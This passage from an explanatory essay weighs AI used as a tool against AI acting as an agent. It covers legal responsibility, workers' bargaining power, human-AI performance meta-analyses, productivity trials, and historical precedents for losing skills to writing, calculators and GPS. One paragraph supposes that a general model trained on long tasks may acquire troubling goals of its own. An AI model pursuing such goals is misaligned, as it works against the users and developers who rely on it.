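Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A chess program is highly capable but only plays chess, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre would allow powerful tools with one or two of the three properties and stop companies from building systems that combine all three at or above human level. But a general chatbot already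 has much of the generality and intelligence, and a programmer can add a good deal of autonomy with a short piece of software that feeds the model's output back to it and lets it use other programs. Karnofsky himself had accepted that turning a tool into an agent would be fairly easy.

### Keeping a person responsible

If the tenant reads the translation of her foreign-language letter and then writes to give notice on her flat, the decision is clearly hers. If an agent gives notice while sorting out her lease, she may blame its developer, and the developer may blame her instructions. Aguirre proposes settling such disputes in advance with a law that makes developers pay for harm caused by systems combining all three of his properties, even when nobody was careless. Tools would face lighter rules, which would also give companies a financial reason to build them.

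The law can hold someone responsible for an AI system's outputs even when nobody approves each one. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. So keeping AI a tool isn't the only way to ensure that someone is responsible for what it does.

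The opposite danger is that a person takes the blame for something she couldn't realistically have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who approves a hundred AI-written contracts in an afternoon is formally responsible for them, but she can't have read them properly.

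Wilmers and colleagues show how easily this could happen. By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They responded by building ways to monitor the agents. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Monitoring may well catch most serious problems, but someone who watches a dashboard knows less about each piece of work than someone who has read it.

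Keeping a person in charge is useful only if she has the time to check the work and the skill to judge it. These conditions apply to tools as well as agents, since a tool can also produce more than its user can read.

### Bargaining power

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI which imitates people tends to replace them, and that workers whose employers no longer need them lose the power to demand a share of what the firm produces. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson calls the situation a trap because these workers also lose political influence, so they may be unable to vote or negotiate their way out. When AI augments workers, the firm still needs them, so they keep that power to demand a share.

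Brynjolfsson also thought that imitating humans was too modest a goal. He imagined that the Greek inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece, such as herding sheep and making pots. Nobody would have needed to work, but living standards would still have been far below today's, because people would have lacked vaccines, aeroplanes and other later inventions. He believed that businesses and governments nevertheless favoured automation too much, partly because governments often tax wages more heavily than income from capital.

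One objection is that people can lose their jobs to a tool too. Suppose an AI tool lets each of the five translators in an office do twice as much work. If customers order twice as many translations, the office still needs all five, but if orders stay the same, it needs the equivalent of two and a half. The AI is a tool in both cases, so whether the translators keep their bargaining power depends on demand.

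The available evidence suggests that job seekers may lose out before people who already have jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. At Anthropic itself, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. About a third of the managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering reported hiring less because of AI. Anthropic sells Claude and isn't a typical employer, and these figures don't separate the effect of tools from that of agents.

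The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their activity (Anthropic, 2026). Those who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and their chances of finding a new job. This may be because people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more to it. Respondents were more worried about other people's jobs than about their own, and over a third thought that a junior colleague had more than a 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year. AI can increase a worker's bargaining power while reducing that of the people who would have joined her team.

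### Has use stayed tool-like?

The Economic Index is one of the few large sources of evidence on how much people delegate. Its March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), describes how an automated system sorts conversations into five types, which Anthropic then groups as automation or augmentation. The examples below apply the types to the tenant and her landlord's letter.

| Type | What the tenant might do | Counted as |
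|---|---|---|
| Directive | Ask for a translation and take the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Ask for a reply, then ask for a politer version | Automation |
| Task iteration | Work out the reply with Claude, draft by draft | Augmentation |
| Validation | Write the reply herself and ask Claude to check it | Augmentation |
| Learning | Ask what a break clause is | Augmentation |

These groups don't match the distinction between tools and agents. The tenant decides what to send in all five cases, so Claude acts as a tool even in the two that count as automation. The index measures how much of the work people hand over, not whether the AI then acts on the result.

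Anthropic reported in September 2025 that about half of the use on Claude.ai, its chat service, was automated, compared with 77 per cent among businesses that connected their own software to Claude. By February 2026, according to its March report, augmentation had risen slightly on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in the business channel. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also much less likely than newer users to give it an instruction and leave it to do the rest, and more often worked through a task with it. Early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, but in chat, at least, experience doesn't seem to lead people to delegate more.

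The June edition gives a different impression because it looks more closely at products designed for longer tasks. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code, which can carry out programming and other work over many steps, scored on average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, an assistant for office tasks. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work within the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when the products ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet, so the choice of product probably matters more than the choice of model.

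Software companies report more dramatic figures for their own code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its main codebase in May. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2026 it put the AI-generated share of its code at 75 per cent. These figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI coding products.

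These figures also measure who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. An engineer who specifies each function, reads what Claude writes and asks for changes is using a tool, even if she types none of the code. Her work would add to the 80 per cent, but so would that of an engineer who asks for a whole feature and merges it unread. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 thought they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their work. That figure is closer to a measure of delegation, but it is now old, and the growth in agents' working hours since then suggests that delegation has increased a good deal, at least at Anthropic.

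### When one product can do both

Many AI products now offer a choice like the one Karnofsky saw in Watson. A coding assistant can propose a change to a file or make the change itself, depending on the permissions its user grants. The case for tool-like AI therefore has to be about particular uses of a product rather than the kind of product it is.

The argument about seeing the result first can easily be adapted to this. The tenant can let an agent search for flats all night, since a poor list does her little harm, and require it to ask before it writes to her landlord or pays a deposit. She gets most of the speed that Gwern wanted and still checks the actions where a mistake would be serious. Much then depends on the default settings, because many people never change them.

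A person can also still be held responsible for the few important steps she approves, but hardly for thousands of small ones. For those, it makes more sense to hold the company that built or deployed the agent responsible, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

The argument that a tool needs no goals of its own is the weakest. It still holds for a route planner, but a general model trained to complete long tasks is the same system even when its user asks it only for advice. If such a model has acquired troubling goals, individual users can't solve the problem through their settings. Solving it requires better training methods or limits like Aguirre's on which systems companies build.

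They can't do much about bargaining power either. A translator may choose to use AI only as a tool, but her employer decides whether to run the same model as an agent in her place. Even if the employer never does, the possibility may weaken her position when she asks for a rise.

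## Do people with AI outperform people or AI alone?

An employer deciding whether to give a translator an AI system or run the system without her would want to know which produces better translations. Supporters of augmentation often assume that the translator and the system will do best together. Testing this requires comparing a person using AI with both a person working alone and the AI working alone. If the pair outperforms both, researchers call the result synergy.

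In the invented example, Mara with her AI system beat the unaided Jonas by 90 to 70, a gain of 20 in the comparison with the person alone. Suppose the system would score 94 if nobody touched its translations. The comparison with the better of the two alone then shows a small loss:

90 − 94 = −4

Mara translates much better with the system than without it, but her employer would get slightly better translations from the system alone. If the system scored only 60 by itself, Jonas's 70 would be the better solo score, and both comparisons would give +20. Researchers can't distinguish these two situations without testing the AI alone.

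### Results from several hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks were as varied as classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. To put the results on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The result, after a small correction for sample size, is called Hedges' *g*. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

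Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate current language models. Margondai and colleagues caution that many used simple classifiers, which sort items into categories. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
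| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| *g* against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| *g* against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI helped people in both analyses, but on average people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss looks bigger in the update, but the intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference may be due to chance.

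The update also has weaknesses. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight with unusual results reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used outdated models.

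Results also differed widely between experiments. The statistic *I*² estimates the share of variation in results beyond what chance in choosing participants would produce. For the comparison with the better of the two alone, it was 97.7 per cent in 2024 and 93.8 per cent in 2026. Some combinations therefore did much better than average and others much worse, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular office or hospital.

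The kind of task explained part of the difference in 2024. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, a person working with AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. The pair scored 0.19 above the better of the two when the task was to create something, such as text or an image. The creation result came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine details that AI fills in well.

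Whether people or the AI were better at the task made a bigger difference. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone, even though people did much better with AI than without it. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, employers may therefore see their staff improve with AI in jobs that the AI would do better alone.

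There may still be reasons to keep people involved. The law may require a person to decide, in which case the only relevant comparison is with that person working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues add that people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when they lower average performance. An employer might sensibly accept Mara's four-point loss if she catches the one mistranslated dosage that would have harmed a patient. Neither analysis measured what people could do once they no longer had the AI.

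### Wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. That person can accept wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject right advice, which they call under-reliance. For every 100 questions,

pair's right answers = AI's right answers + AI mistakes corrected − right AI answers overruled

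Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's advice. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

We can invent numbers that fit these totals. If people corrected 10 of the AI's 27 mistakes about hotel reviews but overruled 14 of its right answers, they would score 73 + 10 − 14 = 69. If they corrected 20 mistakes about birds and overruled 3 right answers, they would score 73 + 20 − 3 = 90.

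Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, someone who improves on the AI's answers, as people did in the bird task, might make them worse after losing skill.

Automatically accepting the AI's answers, which Margondai and colleagues consider the main way human-AI teams fail, can't by itself explain why a pair does worse than its AI. Anyone who accepted every answer about the hotel reviews would have scored 73, so people who scored 69 must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Over-reliance better explains why some skilled people do worse with AI than alone, because they give up a right answer when the AI disagrees. It also explains why people correct so few of the AI's mistakes.

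If the hotel reviewers were told to trust the AI completely, their score would rise to 73, but they would contribute nothing. It is more promising to divide the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better. A translator might use it to draft the standard clauses of a contract and write the unusual ones herself. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis set such a division in advance, too few to show much. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis.

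Explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference in research from 2024, but in research from 2026 it was associated with larger gains over people working alone. Designers have also tried prompts that slow people down before they accept an answer.

### Felt gains and measured gains

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take. Others did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, while a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

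On average, participants accurately predicted how long tasks would take them alone, but their predictions for working with AI were almost a minute too short. They expected the chatbot to save them more than a minute per task. It saved no significant time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks. On one logic problem, people expected to finish more than two minutes sooner with AI but took nearly two minutes longer, partly because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

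The chatbot replied in about three seconds. Participants spent most of their time writing the prompt and dealing with the answer, so a faster model would hardly have helped. They did find the work easier with AI, rating their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suspect that people mistake this drop in effort for time saved. Less effort is still a benefit, at least when the user doesn't need the practice. All the tasks took less than five minutes, and AI could save more time on longer ones.

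METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar gap in longer professional work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

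The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

Other programmers have gained from similar tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. METR's programmers worked on code they knew very well, in projects averaging over a million lines. Such programmers may be able to fix a fault faster than they could explain it to an AI and check the result.

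METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives raw estimates that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten programmers from the original trial and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the paper describes the data as an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

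The true saving is probably larger, because many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where it would have helped most. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off.

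The programmers' reluctance to work without AI made the trial harder to interpret. Such a refusal counts as dependence here, though they may just be avoiding a slower method, as an accountant might refuse to add up a ledger by hand.

Surveys suggest much larger gains than the trials. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI to quickly do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an attractive display for some data.

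METR doubts these figures too. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven respondents who claimed the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so many programmers may well be faster now, but their impressions are weak evidence of how much faster.

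### More code, but less extra software

Even a real saving on one task may add little to a firm's final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared programmers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier.

The main measure of coding activity was the number of commits, or saved bundles of related changes. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases, the finished versions made available to users, rose by 30 per cent.

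Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for unattended agents, because these agents can't release software themselves. It is therefore fairer to compare 140 per cent with 30 per cent than 180 with 30, though the gap is still large.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate how easily extra code can replace this work using the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of their model, with code *c* and human work *h* equally important and both starting at 1,

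output = ((*c*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent because, as in Amdahl's law, the part left to people limits the gain.

This was not a randomised trial, and programmers may adopt AI just as they start a busy period. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. Commits are also a looser measure than METR's, since someone can make more of them by splitting up the same work. The study provides little evidence about software that companies build for their own use.

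Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't yet show which.

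## Did writing, calculators and navigation devices make people less able?

Generative AI is too new for anyone to know how decades of using it affect a person's abilities. People have used pocket calculators, satellite navigation and search engines for a few decades, and writing for far longer. Critics of each expected its users to lose a skill, so these tools offer some guide to what AI might do.

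### Writing and memory

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention of writing to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will improve the Egyptians' memory and make them wiser. Thamus expects it to make them forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memory. He adds that people who read widely without a teacher will seem knowledgeable while knowing very little. Socrates himself complains that a reader who wants to know what a text means can only reread the same words. He still allows that someone might write things down as reminders for old age.

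People kept training their memories for many centuries after that. Greek and Roman orators, who could read and write, learned long speeches by imagining a building and placing a vivid image of each topic in one of its rooms. In *The Book of Memory* (1990), the historian Mary Carruthers argued that medieval scholars valued memory just as highly and used the layout and decoration of manuscript pages to help them remember the contents. The practice faded after printing made books cheap, presumably in part because scholars who owned a book had less reason to learn it by heart.

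People can still learn the skill. Martin Dresler and colleagues (2017) taught the orators' method to adults with ordinary memories, who practised for half an hour a day over about six weeks. They could recall roughly 26 words from a list of 72 before the training and about 62 afterwards. So Thamus was partly right, in that most modern readers have never done the practice that a trained memory requires.

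Literacy may have done more damage to a skill Thamus didn't mention, the ability to compose a long poem while performing it. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers of epic poetry in Yugoslavia. One of them, Avdo Međedović, couldn't read or write, yet he dictated a poem of more than 12,000 lines, composing it as he went from stock phrases and scenes. Lord argued in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that younger singers who learned songs from printed books came to think of a song as a fixed text, which they memorised, and never learned to compose in performance.

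A study of the Vai people of Liberia comes close to a removal test for writing. The Vai have their own script and usually learn it from friends or relatives, so Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole could compare adults who read it with adults who read nothing, without schooling confusing the comparison as it usually does. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing the script made little difference to general memory or reasoning. Adults who had studied the Qur'an in Arabic were better at recalling a list that grew by one word each time, a task similar to the way they had memorised verses. The effects were narrow and depended on what people had practised. However, Scribner and Cole didn't choose who learned to read, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

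### Calculators in the classroom

The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, published in the 1980s, describes parents and teachers who worried that children would rely on calculators and never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide. By then researchers had run dozens of experiments. In a typical one, some classes used calculators during mathematics lessons while others didn't, and all the pupils took tests before and after.

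Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 such studies in 1986. Pupils who could use calculators in the test scored much higher than pupils working on paper, but this shows only how they did with the calculator. Tests that all pupils took on paper are more informative. In most school years, average pupils who had used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did slightly better on these tests, in both arithmetic and problem solving, than those who hadn't. But in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten and still learning long multiplication and division, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

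In 2003, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculator use, building on her doctoral dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000). Pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held pupils back. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, also reported gains in computation, especially where pupils could use calculators in the test, but very little gain in understanding.

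Margondai and colleagues say the two meta-analyses showed that calculators improved pupils' skills. This is a little generous, since the large gains came from tests that allowed calculators. The results from tests without them do suggest that the parents' fear was exaggerated. Ellington's work isn't a fully independent check on Hembree and Dessart's, because Dessart supervised her dissertation.

The effect of calculators on pupils' arithmetic depends largely on how teachers use them. A 2018 review of research, reported in the Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching*, concluded that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and that teachers should show them how. A teacher might ask pupils to estimate an answer before using a calculator. A pupil who estimates that 48 × 21 is about 1,000 has practised mental arithmetic, and she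 will know she has made a mistake if the screen shows 10,080 instead of 1,008. The Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes the same review's statement that pupils taught this way get better at arithmetic in general and make "less (but better) use" of calculators.

The pupils in these studies generally had arithmetic lessons as well as calculators. The results therefore don't show what happens when a calculator replaces the lessons, or when an adult stops doing sums for twenty years. The shop assistant who struggles without a calculator may have been good at arithmetic when she left school. Ellington called for more research on how well pupils kept their skills after the teaching ended.

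### Following the blue dot

Satellite navigation, or GPS, saves drivers from working out where they are and which way to go. *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load* states that people who keep their eyes on a phone map also tend to pay less attention to their surroundings. This would help explain why several short experiments have found that people learn less about a route when they follow GPS than when they use a paper map or find their own way. But someone who knows little about one route can still be good at navigating.

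Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied the longer-term effect in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* by testing 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had the drivers explore virtual mazes without it. In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to a hidden object. They could remember where the object lay in relation to the landmarks, or learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids". The researchers then left the objects in place but paired the paths differently, so that people who had learned only a rule often went wrong.

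Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, which means that differences in GPS use accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Heavier users also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. In all, lifetime GPS use had a weak but statistically significant relationship with five of the eleven measures.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back, and 13 people came. Those who had used GPS for more hours in between had declined more on the second trial with new pairs (a correlation of −0.68) and on map drawing (−0.52). These relationships are much stronger, but with only 13 people they are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10.

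Dahmani and Bohbot reject the explanation that people with poor spatial memory use GPS more, because heavier users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance in the mazes. On the second trial with new pairs, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse. A driver could therefore use GPS because of a weak spatial memory without thinking of herself as bad at directions.

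In *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, an essay in his newsletter The Third Hemisphere, Tim Requarth nevertheless writes that the study found GPS use caused the decline. He also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 23 studies in which people who used GPS more tended to know less about their surroundings and have a poorer sense of direction. This strengthens the evidence for an association, but it doesn't show whether the GPS use or the poorer navigation came first. Also in 2024, *How is GPS used?*, by Topete, He and colleagues, still described research on GPS and unaided navigation as scarce.

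Requarth's main example comes from the anthropologist Claudio Aporta and the environmental scholar Eric Higgs, who studied Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. The hunters traditionally found their way by reading wind-shaped snowdrifts, animal movements and tides, and by memorising thousands of place names. Elders woke children early and sent them outside to report on the wind and sky. When GPS arrived in the mid-1990s, a hunter could for the first time travel successfully while knowing almost nothing about navigation. During a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard, one elder realised that the GPS was leading the party towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice. He took over and guided them by wind and snowdrifts.

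The party was safe because one member still had the old skill, much as the *Palau*'s navigators recovered because some of them still knew the arithmetic. If all the members had learned to travel by GPS, they might not have noticed the danger. But the account doesn't measure how much skill the community lost, and GPS wasn't the only cause. Snowmobiles had already replaced slow journeys by dog sled, during which older hunters had taught younger ones to read the land. The elders accepted rifles and snowmobiles because a hunter who used them still had to understand the environment. One elder, Alianakuluk, thought GPS was diminishing Inuit wisdom and knowledge.

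### Search engines and memory

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) made the best-known claim that search engines affect memory. In one of their experiments, students typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected them to be erased remembered more. In another experiment, the researchers asked people difficult questions and then had them name the colours in which words were printed. People took longer with words such as "Google", which suggested that not knowing an answer made them think of computers.

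Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from leading journals, and the colour-naming experiment failed to replicate. Margondai and colleagues report that other parts of the work have also failed to replicate, and they no longer count it as evidence. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find an effect similar to the one in the experiment with saved statements, but only when people had reason to trust the computer to save what they typed.

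Even if that effect is real, it gives little support to the claim that search engines damage memory. The students chose not to remember statements that they thought they could look up, as someone might not learn a phone number that is already in her phone. The experiment doesn't show that they would have found it harder to remember something they needed to know.

### Older people who use technology

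*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults, with an average age of about 69, to test two opposing ideas. "Digital dementia" is the idea that a lifetime of using technology weakens the mind, while "technological reserve" is the idea that it encourages habits that protect the mind.

People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had lower odds of cognitive impairment, with an odds ratio of 0.42. Suppose 20 out of every 100 non-users are impaired. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The users' odds are then

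0.42 × 0.25 = 0.105

which means that about 9 or 10 in every 100 users are impaired. In the studies that followed people over time, users went on to decline at about three quarters of the rate of non-users.

These differences are large, but they don't show that technology protects anyone. All the studies were observational, so the researchers didn't decide who would use a computer. Healthy, well-educated people with good pensions are more likely to own a laptop and less likely to develop dementia. The association remained after adjustment for such factors, but the individual studies differed in which ones they adjusted for. Benge and Scullin (2026), in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, count 22 that controlled for health and 15 that controlled for socio-economic status. The psychologist Davide Bruno, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert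 reaction to meta-analysis on digital technology use and cognitive aging*, suggests that genes could make some people both more resilient and more at ease with technology.

Memory loss may also cause people to use technology less. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an American study, people who stopped shopping online had a faster decline in memory. Shopping online may have kept their memories active, but it is at least as likely that they stopped because they already had trouble remembering things such as passwords. Dementia develops over years, so early symptoms could put people off technology long before a doctor diagnoses it.

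*Impact of Internet Use on Cognitive Decline in Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, a study from China, compares each person with themselves at different times, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as genes or childhood schooling. But the study measured changes in internet use and in cognition over the same period, so it can't show which came first. Benge told The Irish Times (2025) that technology might help through complex activities, social connection and ways of compensating for decline. He and Scullin suspect that people with better thinking skills are also more likely to use it.

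Compensation also makes the results harder to interpret. About a quarter of the studies used a diagnosis as their outcome, and doctors diagnose dementia partly by whether someone can manage daily life. A man whose phone reminds him to take his pills may be diagnosed later, even if his memory is no better.

The meta-analysis is still good evidence against the idea that ordinary technology use causes widespread mental decline. If it did, users must already have had an advantage large enough to outweigh the harm. But the meta-analysis provides little evidence about particular skills. Someone who learned to use a smartphone at 60 had to master something new, which may have been good for her, and she could stay mentally sharp while forgetting how to read a map.

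### Complementary and competitive artifacts

In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, distinguished complementary cognitive artifacts from competitive ones. A complementary artifact leaves its user more capable even after she stops using it. A competitive artifact does the work for her, and without it she is no better than before and may be worse.

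The abacus is his standard example of a complementary artifact. David Barner and colleagues (2016) followed 204 Indian schoolchildren for three years, after randomly assigning some of them to learn to use an abacus and then to calculate by picturing one. These children became better at arithmetic than those who had ordinary extra lessons. Their working memory and other basic abilities didn't improve, so the benefit was limited to the skill they had practised.

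Navigation devices are Krakauer's example of a competitive artifact, and short experiments on learning a route support him. He also counts calculators as competitive, but the classroom evidence fits that less well. Except in the fourth grade, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching seem to have done no worse when working without them, and some did better. On the removal test, a complementary artifact has a positive effect *of* the technology, many competitive ones have a negative effect, and calculators in well-run classrooms seem to have an effect near zero.

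How people use a tool can also move it from one group to the other. For example, morphenius does sums mentally before checking them with a calculator. A driver who studies the whole route on her phone and then drives with the phone in her bag is using it much like a paper map. But the design still matters, because neither the phone nor the calculator requires this extra effort, and many people won't bother. Krakauer's distinction is therefore useful for describing what a tool encourages, but less reliable for predicting what its users will lose.

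### Is generative AI different?

Margondai and colleagues argue that these precedents might not apply to generative AI because it composes thoughts and adapts to its user, whereas earlier tools only stored information or did calculations while people composed the thoughts themselves. They present this as a hypothesis with only early and limited support.

The argument does expose a weakness in the reassuring evidence on calculators. Suppose a school needs coaches for 130 pupils and each coach holds 48. A pupil with a calculator must still decide to divide and realise that 2.7 means hiring three coaches. A chatbot can take the question as written and return "three coaches" with an explanation. The calculator studies don't show what happens to pupils who hand over that reasoning too. It may be the easier skill to lose, since research on autopilots suggests that pilots keep their manual skills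 better than their ability to work out what to do next.

But generative AI differs less sharply from earlier tools than the argument implies. GPS plans the journey as well as storing the map, and the evidence of harm is strongest for navigation. People have also long relied on others to compose for them. At the start of the *Phaedrus*, Phaedrus is trying to memorise a speech by Lysias, who made his living by writing speeches for other Athenians to deliver in court. Lord's younger singers took their songs ready-made from books and failed to learn how to compose their own. These cases suggest that people can lose the skill of composing when they hand it over, but also that generative AI is less of a complete break with the past. The difference is that almost anyone can now have nearly anything composed, at little or no cost.

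Socrates complained that a written text can't answer questions, but a reader who doesn't understand a chatbot's answer can ask what it means. A student who uses a chatbot to question her own draft may get more practice at reasoning than she would from a book. If she has it write the draft, Thamus's worry about people who seem to know more than they do applies more to her than to readers, who at least had to read.

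The calculator is probably the most useful precedent for schools. Teachers could still have pupils do some arithmetic by hand because everyone could see which work the calculator did. A teacher who wants pupils to keep composing their own arguments has to decide whether a chatbot may suggest a topic, supply an objection or reorder the paragraphs, and a pupil working at home can easily ask it to do all three.

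## What can people do once the AI is taken away?

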